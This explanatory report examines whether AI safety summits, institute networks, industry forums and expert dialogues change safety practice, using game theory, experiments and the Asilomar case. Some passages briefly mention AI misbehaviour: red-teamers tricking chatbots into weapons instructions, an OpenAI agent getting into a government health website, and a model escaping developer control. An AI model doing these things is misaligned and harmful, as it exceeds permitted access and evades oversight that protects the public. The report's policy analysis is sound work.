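# Do International AI Safety Conferences and Researcher Networks Change Safety Practice? The Evidence

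## The bodies that coordinate AI safety, and how an effect would show

International coordination on AI safety is the joint work of governments, companies and researchers to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm. Nearly all of its institutions are new. In November 2023 the British government brought ministers, AI companies and scientists together at Bletchley Park for the first AI summit in a series. Three more followed, in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Governments, companies and scientists have also set up a network of state testing bodies, an industry association and expert panels, and have issued many declarations.

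Safety practice is what developers and evaluators do to find and reduce the dangers of AI systems: the tests they run, the safeguards and security they build, what they report, and the rules they follow before releasing a model. The bodies that coordinate AI safety have produced plenty of output, and some changes in practice trace back to them, usually along with other causes, but nobody has measured an effect on the risk itself.

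### Four kinds of body

| Kind of body | Main example | Began | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental summit | The AI summits | November 2023 | Governments, with companies and researchers as guests |
| Network of state institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | November 2024 | Institutes from nine countries and the EU |
| Industry forum | Frontier Model Forum | 2023 | Six AI companies |
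| Researchers' meetings and panels | International Dialogues on AI Safety | 2023 | Senior scientists who do not speak for their governments |

Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) report in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that summit hosts are chosen ad hoc, that each host has a large say over the agenda, and that no permanent secretariat follows up promises between meetings. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the summits help share evidence across international divides, give states an occasion for announcements, and bring national rules closer together. Their declarations have no legal force. In New Delhi in February 2026, 86 countries and two international organisations signed a text without concrete commitments, as Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported, and a draft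 in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration 2026* (2026) refers to "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles". Companies sign separate texts at the same events. Sixteen companies made the first such promises in Seoul in May 2024, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has since added more.

The network of state institutes works at a more technical level. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models or studies their risks. The British one is among the largest, with roughly 100 employees and £360 million of public money. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes its staff tricking chatbots into giving instructions for weapons, then passing the results to the companies, which try to fix the flaw. Ten such bodies belong to the Network. Its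 founding text, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024), lists four areas of work (research, testing, guidance and inclusion) and qualifies each with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". Members can agree on a recommended method, but the statement gives them no power to make one another, or any company, use it. Members also have national aims. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the American institute, wrote that the institute would keep advocating US interests in the Network's discussions. China and India have institutes but are not members.

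Industry forums are bodies through which competing companies share safety information or agree on methods. The main one is the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Membership* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members, and its *Our mission* describes a non-profit funded by members' fees and governed by a board of their representatives. The companies that would have to change their behaviour therefore also run the body that recommends the change. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies plan to launch a second forum, a standards body without government oversight, by early 2027. Stan's (2026) *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* says it is modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory body of American stockbrokers.

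Researchers' conferences, panels and unofficial dialogues have the least formal power. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from around the world to discuss extreme risks and, as *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) notes, to argue for international safety standards. Another group of experts from companies, universities and governments drew up *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Such groups control only their own recommendations. Occasionally, though, companies sign a set of principles after a private meeting. In December 2026 several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the Dumfries House Principles, which a conference charity had drafted after King Charles III invited the parties to Scotland. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model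 developers*, LaCasse found it unclear whether the principles bind anyone.

In this report, a rule is binding if someone outside the company can penalize it for breaking the rule. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, is a borderline case but counts as voluntary. It calls for internal controls and outside audits, and President Trump called it morally binding, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported that it creates no new regulatory requirements. In December the signatories accepted dates for carrying it out. But according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), companies "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the end of January 2027, and LaCasse could not establish what would happen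 to a company that missed a deadline. Australia's planned rules would be binding. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes a proposed regulator that could impose "significant penalties", although the government has yet to publish a bill.

In an open letter in October 2026, about 400 scientists argued that voluntary commitments are not enough and called for an international body to oversee containment standards and incident reports (Report.az, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). They may well be right, but a voluntary commitment can still change behaviour, for instance through reputation or because a later rule borrows its wording. Velasco and colleagues say that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on the summit commitments.

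### What "coordinating practice" can mean

People who call for coordination often mean different activities by it, and a body that is good at one may not do another at all.

The simplest is sharing information. A company that discovers a jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, can warn its rivals. Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange this kind of information. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists exploitable flaws, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and dangerous capabilities. Sharing information with rivals differs from reporting an incident to a regulator. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides on the Forum's work, describes reporting as a formal, one-way notice from a company to an authority, and places the Forum outside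 that process.

Agreeing on methods takes longer. Two evaluators who test the same model can get different results because one gave it more reasoning time or scored its answers more generously. The British institute AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (July 2026) announced the Network's first guidance document. Much of the guidance covers which settings to hold constant, how to score answers, and how to draw out a model's best performance.

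Companies also make parallel promises, where each undertakes to do the same sort of thing but does it alone. The Seoul commitments are the standard example. Each signatory promised a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them, and each wrote its own. One company's promise can still depend on what other companies do. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that Anthropic's policy allowed the company to weaken its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them. Mengesha counts this as a relaxation, and it shows that linked promises can lower standards as well as raise them.

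Dividing research would mean agreeing on who studies what, so that laboratories neither duplicate work nor leave gaps. So far, neither the Singapore Consensus nor the Frontier Model Forum's funding of outside research assigns problems to anyone. The Singapore Consensus sets out shared priorities in the hope that funders will use them. The Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) records more than $10 million for outside research through a partner fund, including a test of models' knowledge of virology.

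Joint action in an emergency is the least developed of these activities, and arguably the one for which coordination matters most. Mengesha argues that safety frameworks concentrate on prevention inside one company, so companies and governments would be having their most important conversations for the first time during a crisis. Other fields settle some of this beforehand. The International Health Regulations require states to report warning signs of an outbreak within a time limit, and the International Atomic Energy Agency provides common terms for classifying nuclear incidents. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers and agencies would file "if-then" plans in advance. The Paris Call of November 2026 is a small step toward such planning, as its signatories promise early warnings and shutdowns when systems go wrong. But BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs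 international declaration on AI safety and security* counted only six countries and ten companies backing it, and the United States, China, Google and Meta were not among them.

Antitrust law is another obstacle to cooperation between labs. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, discusses possible forms of cooperation, including an agreement to pause development once a model crosses a safety threshold. A competition authority could see rivals who agree to hold back a product as a cartel restricting output. Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter useful cooperation, whether or not a court would find a breach.

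### Output, practice and risk

A meeting can have three levels of effect, and claims that it "worked" often fail to distinguish them. An output is a text or body that exists because of the meeting. A practice change is someone acting differently because of it, and a risk reduction is harm becoming less likely as a result. The Network's guidance document, for example, is an output. If an outside evaluator reads it and reruns a test with better settings, practice has changed. If the new test reveals a dangerous ability that the old one would have missed, and the developer holds the model back until it has a safeguard, the risk has fallen. Each step can fail independently, since the evaluator may ignore the document, or follow it and learn nothing new.

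Some evidence suggests that the first step often fails. Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* says that guidance is outpacing implementation, and the Singapore Consensus states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If so, the problem in those cases was a lack of adoption, which another document on methods would not have fixed. Velasco and colleagues are more positive, writing that the summits empowered safety teams inside AI companies. This claim about practice is plausible, but it appears in a policy memo that drew on a workshop with summit organisers, and the memo doesn't name a team or a decision that changed as a result.

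Establishing such a claim requires knowing the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the meeting, network or promise. Suppose ten AI companies attend a summit in May and promise to publish safety frameworks. By the following February, eight have done so, compared with three of ten similar companies that did not attend. Suppose also that six of the eight already had drafts before they were invited, which may be why they agreed to attend, and that a seventh wrote its framework because a new law required one. Those seven would have published without the summit, so the summit caused one framework, rather than the five suggested by comparing the two groups. An outside observer can count how many companies in each group published, but cannot observe how many attendees would have published without the summit.

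The comparison can also understate the summit's effect. It would do so if the three companies that did not attend copied their frameworks from those that did. And a promise that stops a company from dropping a test under commercial pressure produces no visible change.

There have been four summits, there is one Network, and only a few companies build the most capable models, so there is very little data for statistical analysis. Members also select themselves. A company must show that it has safety reviews capable of delaying a release before it may join the Frontier Model Forum, so a finding that members review their models more carefully than other firms would be almost no evidence that membership had an effect.

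Much of the exchange is confidential because publishing a jailbreak helps attackers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members shared vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that this supported their safety work, but it gives no counts and describes no case. The people best placed to know whether the sharing changed anything also have an interest in saying that it did.

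Laws are taking effect over the same period as the promises. Tam, in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, notes that California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, that New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and that Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. The White House Accord's signatories agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. A company that hires one may be honoring the Accord, preparing for the Illinois law, or both.

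New AI capabilities also make the effect of summits harder to identify, because they give companies and governments their own reasons to act. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks worldwide. Australia announced its mandatory rules on the day it released the recommendations of a review into how an OpenAI agent had got into a government health website. A summit declaration is unlikely to have prompted either decision.

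No single kind of evidence overcomes all these problems. Theory and the history of other technologies suggest when meetings and promises should matter. Experiments and statistical studies of conferences and trade associations come closest to isolating a cause, but they cover fields other than AI. Evidence from AI itself (summit documents, audits of company promises, joint tests, disclosures by rivals and expert reports) bears more directly on the question but rarely allows a clean comparison.

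## Theory: when meeting and sharing should change behaviour

Whether a meeting can change a company's behaviour depends on why the company was going to act badly. A company may skip a safety test because it expects its rivals to skip theirs, and a meeting can correct that expectation. Or it may skip the test because skipping is more profitable whatever its rivals do, and then better information about them won't change its decision. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, makes this distinction exact.

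### Two developers and a safety test

Suppose two developers each decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to pay for a safety test before releasing a model. If both test, each gets a payoff of 4. If neither tests, each gets 2. A developer that tests alone gets 0, because it pays for the test and loses customers to a faster rival. The payoff to a developer that skips the test while its rival runs one is still unspecified.

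Let that payoff be 3, and let p be the probability a developer gives to its rival testing. Its expected payoffs are:

- from testing, 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p
- from skipping, 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2

Testing is at least as good as skipping when 4p ≥ p + 2, or p ≥ 2/3, where p is the chance that the other developer tests. A developer that puts this chance at 0.5 expects 2 from testing and 2.5 from skipping, so it skips. If a meeting raises its estimate to 0.7, it expects 2.8 from testing and 2.7 from skipping, so it tests without anyone having to threaten or pay it. Game theorists call this situation an assurance game.

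Now suppose the payoff from skipping alone is 5, perhaps because the first company to release wins the market. Skipping is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p) = 3p + 2, and testing is at least as good only if 4p ≥ 3p + 2, which requires p ≥ 2, an impossible probability. Even a developer certain that its rival will test prefers 5 to 4. In this prisoner's dilemma, both skip and get 2 each, although both would get 4 if they tested. More generally, if the payoff from skipping alone is t, testing is worthwhile only if a developer believes its rival will test with probability at least 2/(6 − t). This threshold reaches 1 when t is 4, so talk cannot help when t is higher.

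A penalty can make testing the better choice. Suppose a developer that skips testing has an even chance of being caught and fined 3, for an expected loss of 1.5. Skipping is then worth 3p + 0.5, and testing is better once p exceeds 1/2. With enforcement like this, confidence matters again, so meetings and penalties can complement each other.

Verification can also work without a fine if the developers face the same choice repeatedly. Each can test for as long as its rival does and stop for good once it learns that the rival has skipped testing. Suppose a developer values a payoff in the next round at a fraction d of the same payoff now. Cheating yields 5 once and 2 in every later round, while mutual testing yields 4 in every round, so cheating brings no gain if 4 ≥ 5(1 − d) + 2d, or d ≥ 1/3. If the cheater gets 5 in each of k rounds before the rival notices, the condition becomes dᵏ ≥ 1/3.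 With d at 0.9, cooperation is sustainable if detection takes ten rounds but not if it takes eleven.

Even in the friendlier version, a sceptical rival should discount a developer's promise to test. A developer that intends to skip testing gets 3 if its rival tests and only 2 if the rival doesn't, so it too gains by promising to test. Meetings ought to work better when participants bring something that is hard to fake, such as test results.

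### Which situation AI companies are in

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common idea that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) It argues that racing increases risks, that the benefits of winning may be smaller than supporters of racing suppose, and that racing makes the other side more likely to race. If that is right, the best response to restraint may be restraint, as it is when the payoff for skipping is 3.

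Whether meeting and sharing change behaviour may depend on how dangerous the technology is. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that each choose how fast to develop, at any speed from 0 to 1. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g, which is less than 1. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β.

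The result is easiest to see if the risk is a constant λ whenever the leader is past the safety line. Racing adds 1 − g more capability per unit of time than keeping pace with safety. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), so both prefer racing together to slowing down together when λ is below that amount. A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress still reduces its profits. Racing therefore remains the best reply to a racing rival until λ exceeds (1 − g)α. Between the two cutoffs, racing and mutual restraint are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

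In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the risk is equivalent to a constant 0.9. A leader that slows until its rival catches up, and then has to race again, earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. The leader therefore races for a gain of about 1.5 percent, although both firms would do better if both slowed. A credible meeting could plausibly change a decision that close. It could not do so when the risk is below the lower cutoff, because both firms then prefer racing to slowing down together. They prefer this because the model includes only their own lost profits. Firms that gave some weight to everyone else's losses would slow down more readily.

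People in a laboratory behaved partly as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices on their opponent's choice in the previous round, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. A company may therefore find it harder to keep its promises when it is behind.

### The case for coordination

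Much safety knowledge is a public good, meaning that people benefit from it even if they did not pay for it. Suppose a test for dangerous biological knowledge costs $3 million to develop and is worth $1 million to each of six developers. None of them would build it alone, though together they would gain a net $3 million. An industry forum can split the cost, but each member would still prefer that the other five paid, which is a reason to collect the money through membership fees. Mengesha finds the same problem in preparing for AI failures, where the benefits are spread across society but the costs fall on whoever must slow development or keep staff and equipment on standby.

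Agreeing on common standards is easier. Evaluators may argue about which format to use for reporting results, but once most of them use one, an evaluator that uses another only makes its own results harder to compare. Coordination can also prevent duplicated work if two institutes learn in time that they are building the same test. Some duplication is worth keeping, however, because a second team working independently may catch the first team's mistakes.

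Trust raises p directly. It may also reduce hostility, meaning how much a company minds if a particular rival wins. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), reducing hostility always lowers the danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models competition between states, similarly finds that when the rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind does not use a risky technology until it has caught up.

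Experts can change the payoffs themselves. Haas's *Introduction* (1992) to a journal issue on "epistemic communities" describes them as networks of recognised experts who share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical policy aim. Officials who face an unfamiliar technical problem turn to these experts to learn what is at stake, then use what they learn to work out their state's interests. If the experts also gain positions in ministries and international secretariats, their influence can last. A government that comes to see an untested model as a danger to itself no longer assigns a payoff of 5 to skipping the test.

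To test whether experts had this effect, the contributors to that issue compared the same country's policymakers over time, and compared countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not. They credited experts with shaping negotiations on nuclear arms control, whaling and the ozone layer. Haas also set limits to the theory. A study of economic planning after the Second World War found that agreement among experts mattered only in areas away from political conflict, and the distribution of power between states still strongly affected whether governments followed expert advice. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, notes that most later research looks only at groups of scientists and examines single cases, which makes it hard to know how often such groups fail.

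Haas's definition of an epistemic community requires shared beliefs about causes. A conference does not meet that definition if its researchers disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, however eminent they are.

### Promises that are easy to keep

In the early 1990s several scholars of international law observed that states mostly keep their treaties despite little enforcement, and concluded that openness, technical help and better ways of settling disputes matter more than punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that states can choose treaties they would have little trouble keeping. They gave the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the local orchestras. She counts the wrong notes at concerts, finds no more than in a district that made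 no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking that an orchestra that rehearses less can choose easier music.

Their alternative measure is depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty makes a state depart from what it would have done without one. Deep cooperation needs enforcement because, as cooperation deepens, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In their worked example, two states start with tariffs of 100 percent and value next period's payoff at 95 percent of this period's. The threat of two periods of retaliation can protect a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than 37.19 percent.

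Some historical cases support them. The SALT II arms treaty limited launchers and bombers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Governments strengthened enforcement as trade agreements became more demanding. Under the older trade regime, an accused state could block a ruling against it, and sanctions were used only once. The World Trade Organization automatically authorises retaliation unless the offender stops or pays compensation. Ambiguous wording and lack of capacity also do not explain every violation. For example, under the naval treaty negotiated in Washington after the First World War, Japan built a cruiser 20 percent larger than it had announced.

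Applied to AI, the objection is that a company could keep every promise in its safety framework and still do nothing it had not already planned. This is a good objection, and a high rate of compliance does not answer it. But shallow promises can still be valuable, because, as Downs and colleagues accept, a small departure from existing plans can bring large benefits. They also acknowledge that some deep agreements had no enforcement provisions, including the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles in Europe, though they suspect that the collapse of the Soviet system explains much of this. In an assurance game, promises can be both deep and self-enforcing. For example, a developer that had skipped tests because it distrusted its rivals could start running them without anyone threatening it.

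### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

Sharing information can also make a race more dangerous. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. When µ is large, capability therefore affects who wins more than reducing safety does. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

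For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| µ | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When all capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety if the runner-up is close behind. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the big risks, and a weak team wins only if its rivals are also weak. In the top row, moving from private to public knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 33 to 42 percent, which is worrying for coordination. But in the bottom row, where teams are less hostile and skill matters less, the same move lowers it from 56 to 42 percent. The risk is never higher when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, but teams can hardly avoid knowing their own abilities.

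The result also depends on the best-scoring team always winning. When Emery-Xu, Park and Trager let luck affect the outcome in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), they found that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead is very likely to decide the race. Otherwise, the more important effect is that rivals who discover they are far apart compete less. They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. They illustrate the danger of public knowledge with Sputnik, whose very public launch started a close race in space. They picked both cases to fit the model, so the cases don't test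 it.

In these two models, each side chooses its level of safety once. Openness looks better in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can watch each other and respond. A firm whose progress stays hidden until release can speed up unnoticed and build a lead that its rival cannot undo. At intermediate levels of risk, mutual restraint may hold only if the delay between developing an AI model and revealing it is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten that delay.

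All of this concerns knowledge of how capable a rival is, but an industry forum can share a method for blocking jailbreaks without revealing anyone's progress. Sharing knowledge that helps a rival can sometimes even secure restraint in return. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the lagging side gives up one risky kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. The kind of information a safety body's members share therefore probably matters more than the amount.

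### Leaks, weak methods and delayed laws

Some safety findings are dangerous to share. A method for drawing out a model's full abilities helps an evaluator measure them, but it may also help a developer build a stronger model or a criminal misuse one. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?* (2025) proposes sorting information by whether it is proprietary, whether it could advance capabilities, and how much harm a leak could do. Institutes would share low-risk information with the whole network by default, decide case by case whether to share the middle category, and share the most sensitive material only with trusted allies. This addresses the danger in principle, but the findings most useful to another evaluator will often be the sensitive ones, so a large network may end up exchanging mainly the safe and less useful material.

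A group can also agree too early on a method that does not work. Mengesha cites research finding that even sophisticated tests of AI models' hacking abilities miss much of the real-world risk. If every institute adopted such a test, they would all make the same mistake, and their agreement would make the result look more reliable. Mengesha prefers compatible procedures, reviewed regularly, to uniform ones. That seems right for methods, although it gives up some of the comparability that standards were supposed to provide.

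The last objection is that voluntary work takes the place of law. Officials have limited time, and a company can point to its promises as proof that no law is needed. Mengesha answers that an imperfect arrangement now is better than a perfect one later, particularly when institutions have to learn by practising, and that lasting international arrangements often begin with a few participants. The history of trade rules fits this view, since a strong system grew out of a weak one. But Mengesha's answer assumes that the early arrangement does not delay the later one, which critics doubt and theory cannot settle.

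### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Another obstacle is that companies and governments may agree that there is a catastrophe to avoid without knowing how close it is. In experiments on climate cooperation, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found that fear of crossing a known danger threshold turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, and that groups then nearly always avoid the danger. This held even when groups were uncertain how bad the catastrophe would be, but uncertainty about where the threshold lay brought the prisoner's dilemma back.

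A second experiment, described in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), measured how much uncertainty it takes. Players in groups of ten each received €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on poker chips for the common good. Each could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1. Each contributed chip paid every player €0.05. If the group contributed fewer chips than the threshold, each player lost €15. Before contributing, players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding. Ten groups played under each of five conditions.

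| Where the threshold lay | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 80% |
| Between 145 and 155 | 40% |
| Between 140 and 160 | 0% |
| Between 135 and 165 | 0% |
| Between 100 and 200 | 0% |

The chip prices explain why cooperation collapsed where it did. A group could reach only 100 with cheap chips, so players also had to buy expensive ones to reach the threshold. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.05 to its buyer. If the threshold could be anywhere from 145 to 155, one more chip also cuts the chance of losing €15 by about 10 percentage points. That is worth €1.50, so even a selfish player should buy the chip. If the range is 140 to 160, the chip cuts the chance by only 5 points, which is worth €0.75, so a selfish player would not buy it. Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted this kind of dividing line in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about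 Climate Tipping Points*, and the players' behaviour changed sharply around it.

Narrowing the uncertainty halfway through a game helps less. Hurlstone and colleagues had 240 people play in groups of six for ten rounds. Each player started with $40 and could give up to $4 a round. If a group gave less than the threshold in total, its members lost 90 percent of what they had left. In the uncertain conditions, players first knew only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. In round six, some groups learned that it lay between $108 and $132. This warning increased cooperation and made catastrophe less likely, but not reliably so. A warning that narrowed the range only to $84 to $156 did not have this effect.

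Communication did help in some of these games. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier study in which the software made three poor players give the maximum and three rich players give nothing for the first three rounds. Without communication, the groups stayed in that pattern. When players could announce how much they intended to give, the rich signalled that they would make up the difference, and groups avoided catastrophe far more often. Players in that study knew the threshold. In several experiments where the threshold was uncertain, players pledged less than they had proposed and then gave less than they had pledged.

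If companies behave similarly, joint research that shows where dangerous capabilities begin could encourage cooperation more than further promises would. That is far from certain, because the players were volunteers risking small sums, each game had one threshold that applied to everyone, and the instructions stated the payoffs. AI may have many thresholds or none, and companies that compete for customers gain from a rival's restraint in ways that the players could not.

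### Planning for failed prevention

Mengesha criticises company policies for stopping at prevention. Even safeguards that worked 99 percent of the time would sometimes fail in a system as complicated as the AI economy, and an accident at one company can quickly become a problem for cloud providers, hospitals and governments. Safety frameworks have triggers for separate kinds of hazard, but none for a model that escapes its developer's control without improving itself, or for a cyberattack that disables a laboratory's biosafety systems. Companies also have reason to leave these gaps, because a clear public plan limits their freedom to bargain with regulators and competitors.

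Under Mengesha's remedy, the registry of "if-then" plans, an independent panel with rotating members would write a set of emergency scenarios. For each one, participants would file their plans in a standard form, including the resources they have set aside. A public authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and conflicts, and update the scenarios with lessons from drills and real incidents. A company with good plans could get lighter regulation or access to public computing power. A company that failed to act when its own trigger was met could lose a bond it had paid in advance.

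The bond matters more than Mengesha's account suggests. Mengesha writes that transparency may be enough without legal commitments, and cites Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment as evidence that uncertainty undermines cooperation. But the players in that experiment had already told one another what they intended to do, and every group facing one of the three widest ranges for the threshold still failed. They did not know where the threshold was, and a registry of response plans would not have told them. The registry looks more useful for emergencies in which everyone wants to cooperate and needs to know whom to call and who shuts down what. When a company would lose a lot by acting, a plan without a bond is another promise that is easy to make. Mengesha acknowledges this risk, and also the risk that companies will treat filing a plan as sufficient preparation.

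### Predictions for the later evidence

The arguments above lead to different expectations about what the AI bodies have done, and the record can count for or against them.

- If distrust is the main obstacle, companies should test more after they see proof that rivals do, even without penalties. If skipping pays regardless, they should weaken their promises when competition grows, starting with companies that have fallen behind.
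- If the promises are shallow, companies should keep the cheap ones, such as publishing a document, much more often than the expensive ones, such as delaying a release. A high overall rate in audits of the Seoul commitments would then mean little.
- Members of an industry forum should exchange flaws and attack methods more readily than information about their progress. Competition law pushes in the same direction, so this pattern alone would not show which cause was at work.
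- Joint tests should affect decisions most when they narrow a disagreement about where danger begins. Tests that only make reports easier to compare should improve evaluators' methods and leave developers' release decisions alone.
- If experts shape how governments see their interests, policy should shift first in countries where those experts advise officials, and should shift least where the economic or military stakes are highest.
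- If voluntary work displaces law, governments that rely on promises should legislate later or more weakly than similar governments that do not. If it prepares the way, their laws should reuse the promises' wording and add penalties.

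## Case histories: conferences and safety bodies in other technologies

Experts or companies met and agreed on limits for gene splicing, missile defence, nuclear power and human gene editing, long enough ago for historians to ask what changed. In the first three cases, laboratories, governments and power companies changed their behaviour. In gene editing, a scientist did in 2018 what the organisers of an international summit had called irresponsible in 2015. In all four cases, the events after the meeting are much easier to establish than whether the meeting caused them.

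### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Nobody knew whether a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus could harm people outside the laboratory. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* points out that many of the researchers were biochemists, who had less experience of handling biological hazards than microbiologists.

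In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists to suspend two kinds of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, one put genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into self-copying DNA, and the other joined self-copying DNA to DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses. Leading experimenters agreed to stop. The letter also called for an international meeting, and about 140 people, most of them biologists, gathered at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975.

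Scientists at the 1975 Asilomar genetics conference argued a good deal. Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference* reports Berg's observation that scientists acknowledged the risks of other people's experiments but not of their own. One participant warned that doing nothing would bring a public backlash and legislation. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records that by the end there was "virtually unanimous acceptance" that every experiment needed containment, both physical (such as sealed cabinets) and biological (such as bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory). Experiments suspected of being more dangerous needed stronger containment. Participants voted on positions, and the organisers then redrafted the statement to reflect the votes and later written comments.

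The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of this research, issued guidelines in 1976. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* calls the Asilomar statement their blueprint and credits it with influencing the biosafety levels that laboratories around the world still use. University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) says compliance is mandatory at every institution that receives NIH money for such work. Some experiments need advance approval from both NIH and a local biosafety committee. These still include giving microbes resistance to drugs, one of the concerns of the 1974 letter.

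A biologist who ignored the guidelines could therefore endanger a whole university's funding. But according to Third World Network (2020), firms and institutes without public money for genetic engineering do not need a biosafety committee unless they handle certain listed pathogens. By this report's definitions, the rules were binding on grant holders and voluntary for nearly everyone else.

Asilomar is the clearest of the four cases because the path from conference to changed practice is short and well documented. But the historian Susan Wright, quoted in Biosafety Now's *Spineless again*, argues that NIH had already decided to develop voluntary controls and that the conference was designed to support this decision. NIH also helped pay for the meeting, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. If Wright is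 correct, some guidelines would have appeared without Asilomar, and the conference mainly contributed their content and the scientists' consent. That consent probably mattered, because no funder could monitor every laboratory.

American scientists also had European help in writing the rules. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes the European Molecular Biology Organization as a key actor in developing the guidelines in both the United States and Europe.

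Grace (2015) examined the Asilomar episode in *The Asilomar Conference*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. According to MIRI's summary, *New report* (2015), the specific dangers that prompted the meeting turned out to be effectively nonexistent, and experts disagree about whether the scientists should have known this at the time. The conference does appear to have improved general laboratory safety. It also plausibly averted regulation, which some people would consider a success and others a failure. So although Asilomar is a good example of a conference changing practice, it is a poor example of one reducing the risk its organisers had in mind.

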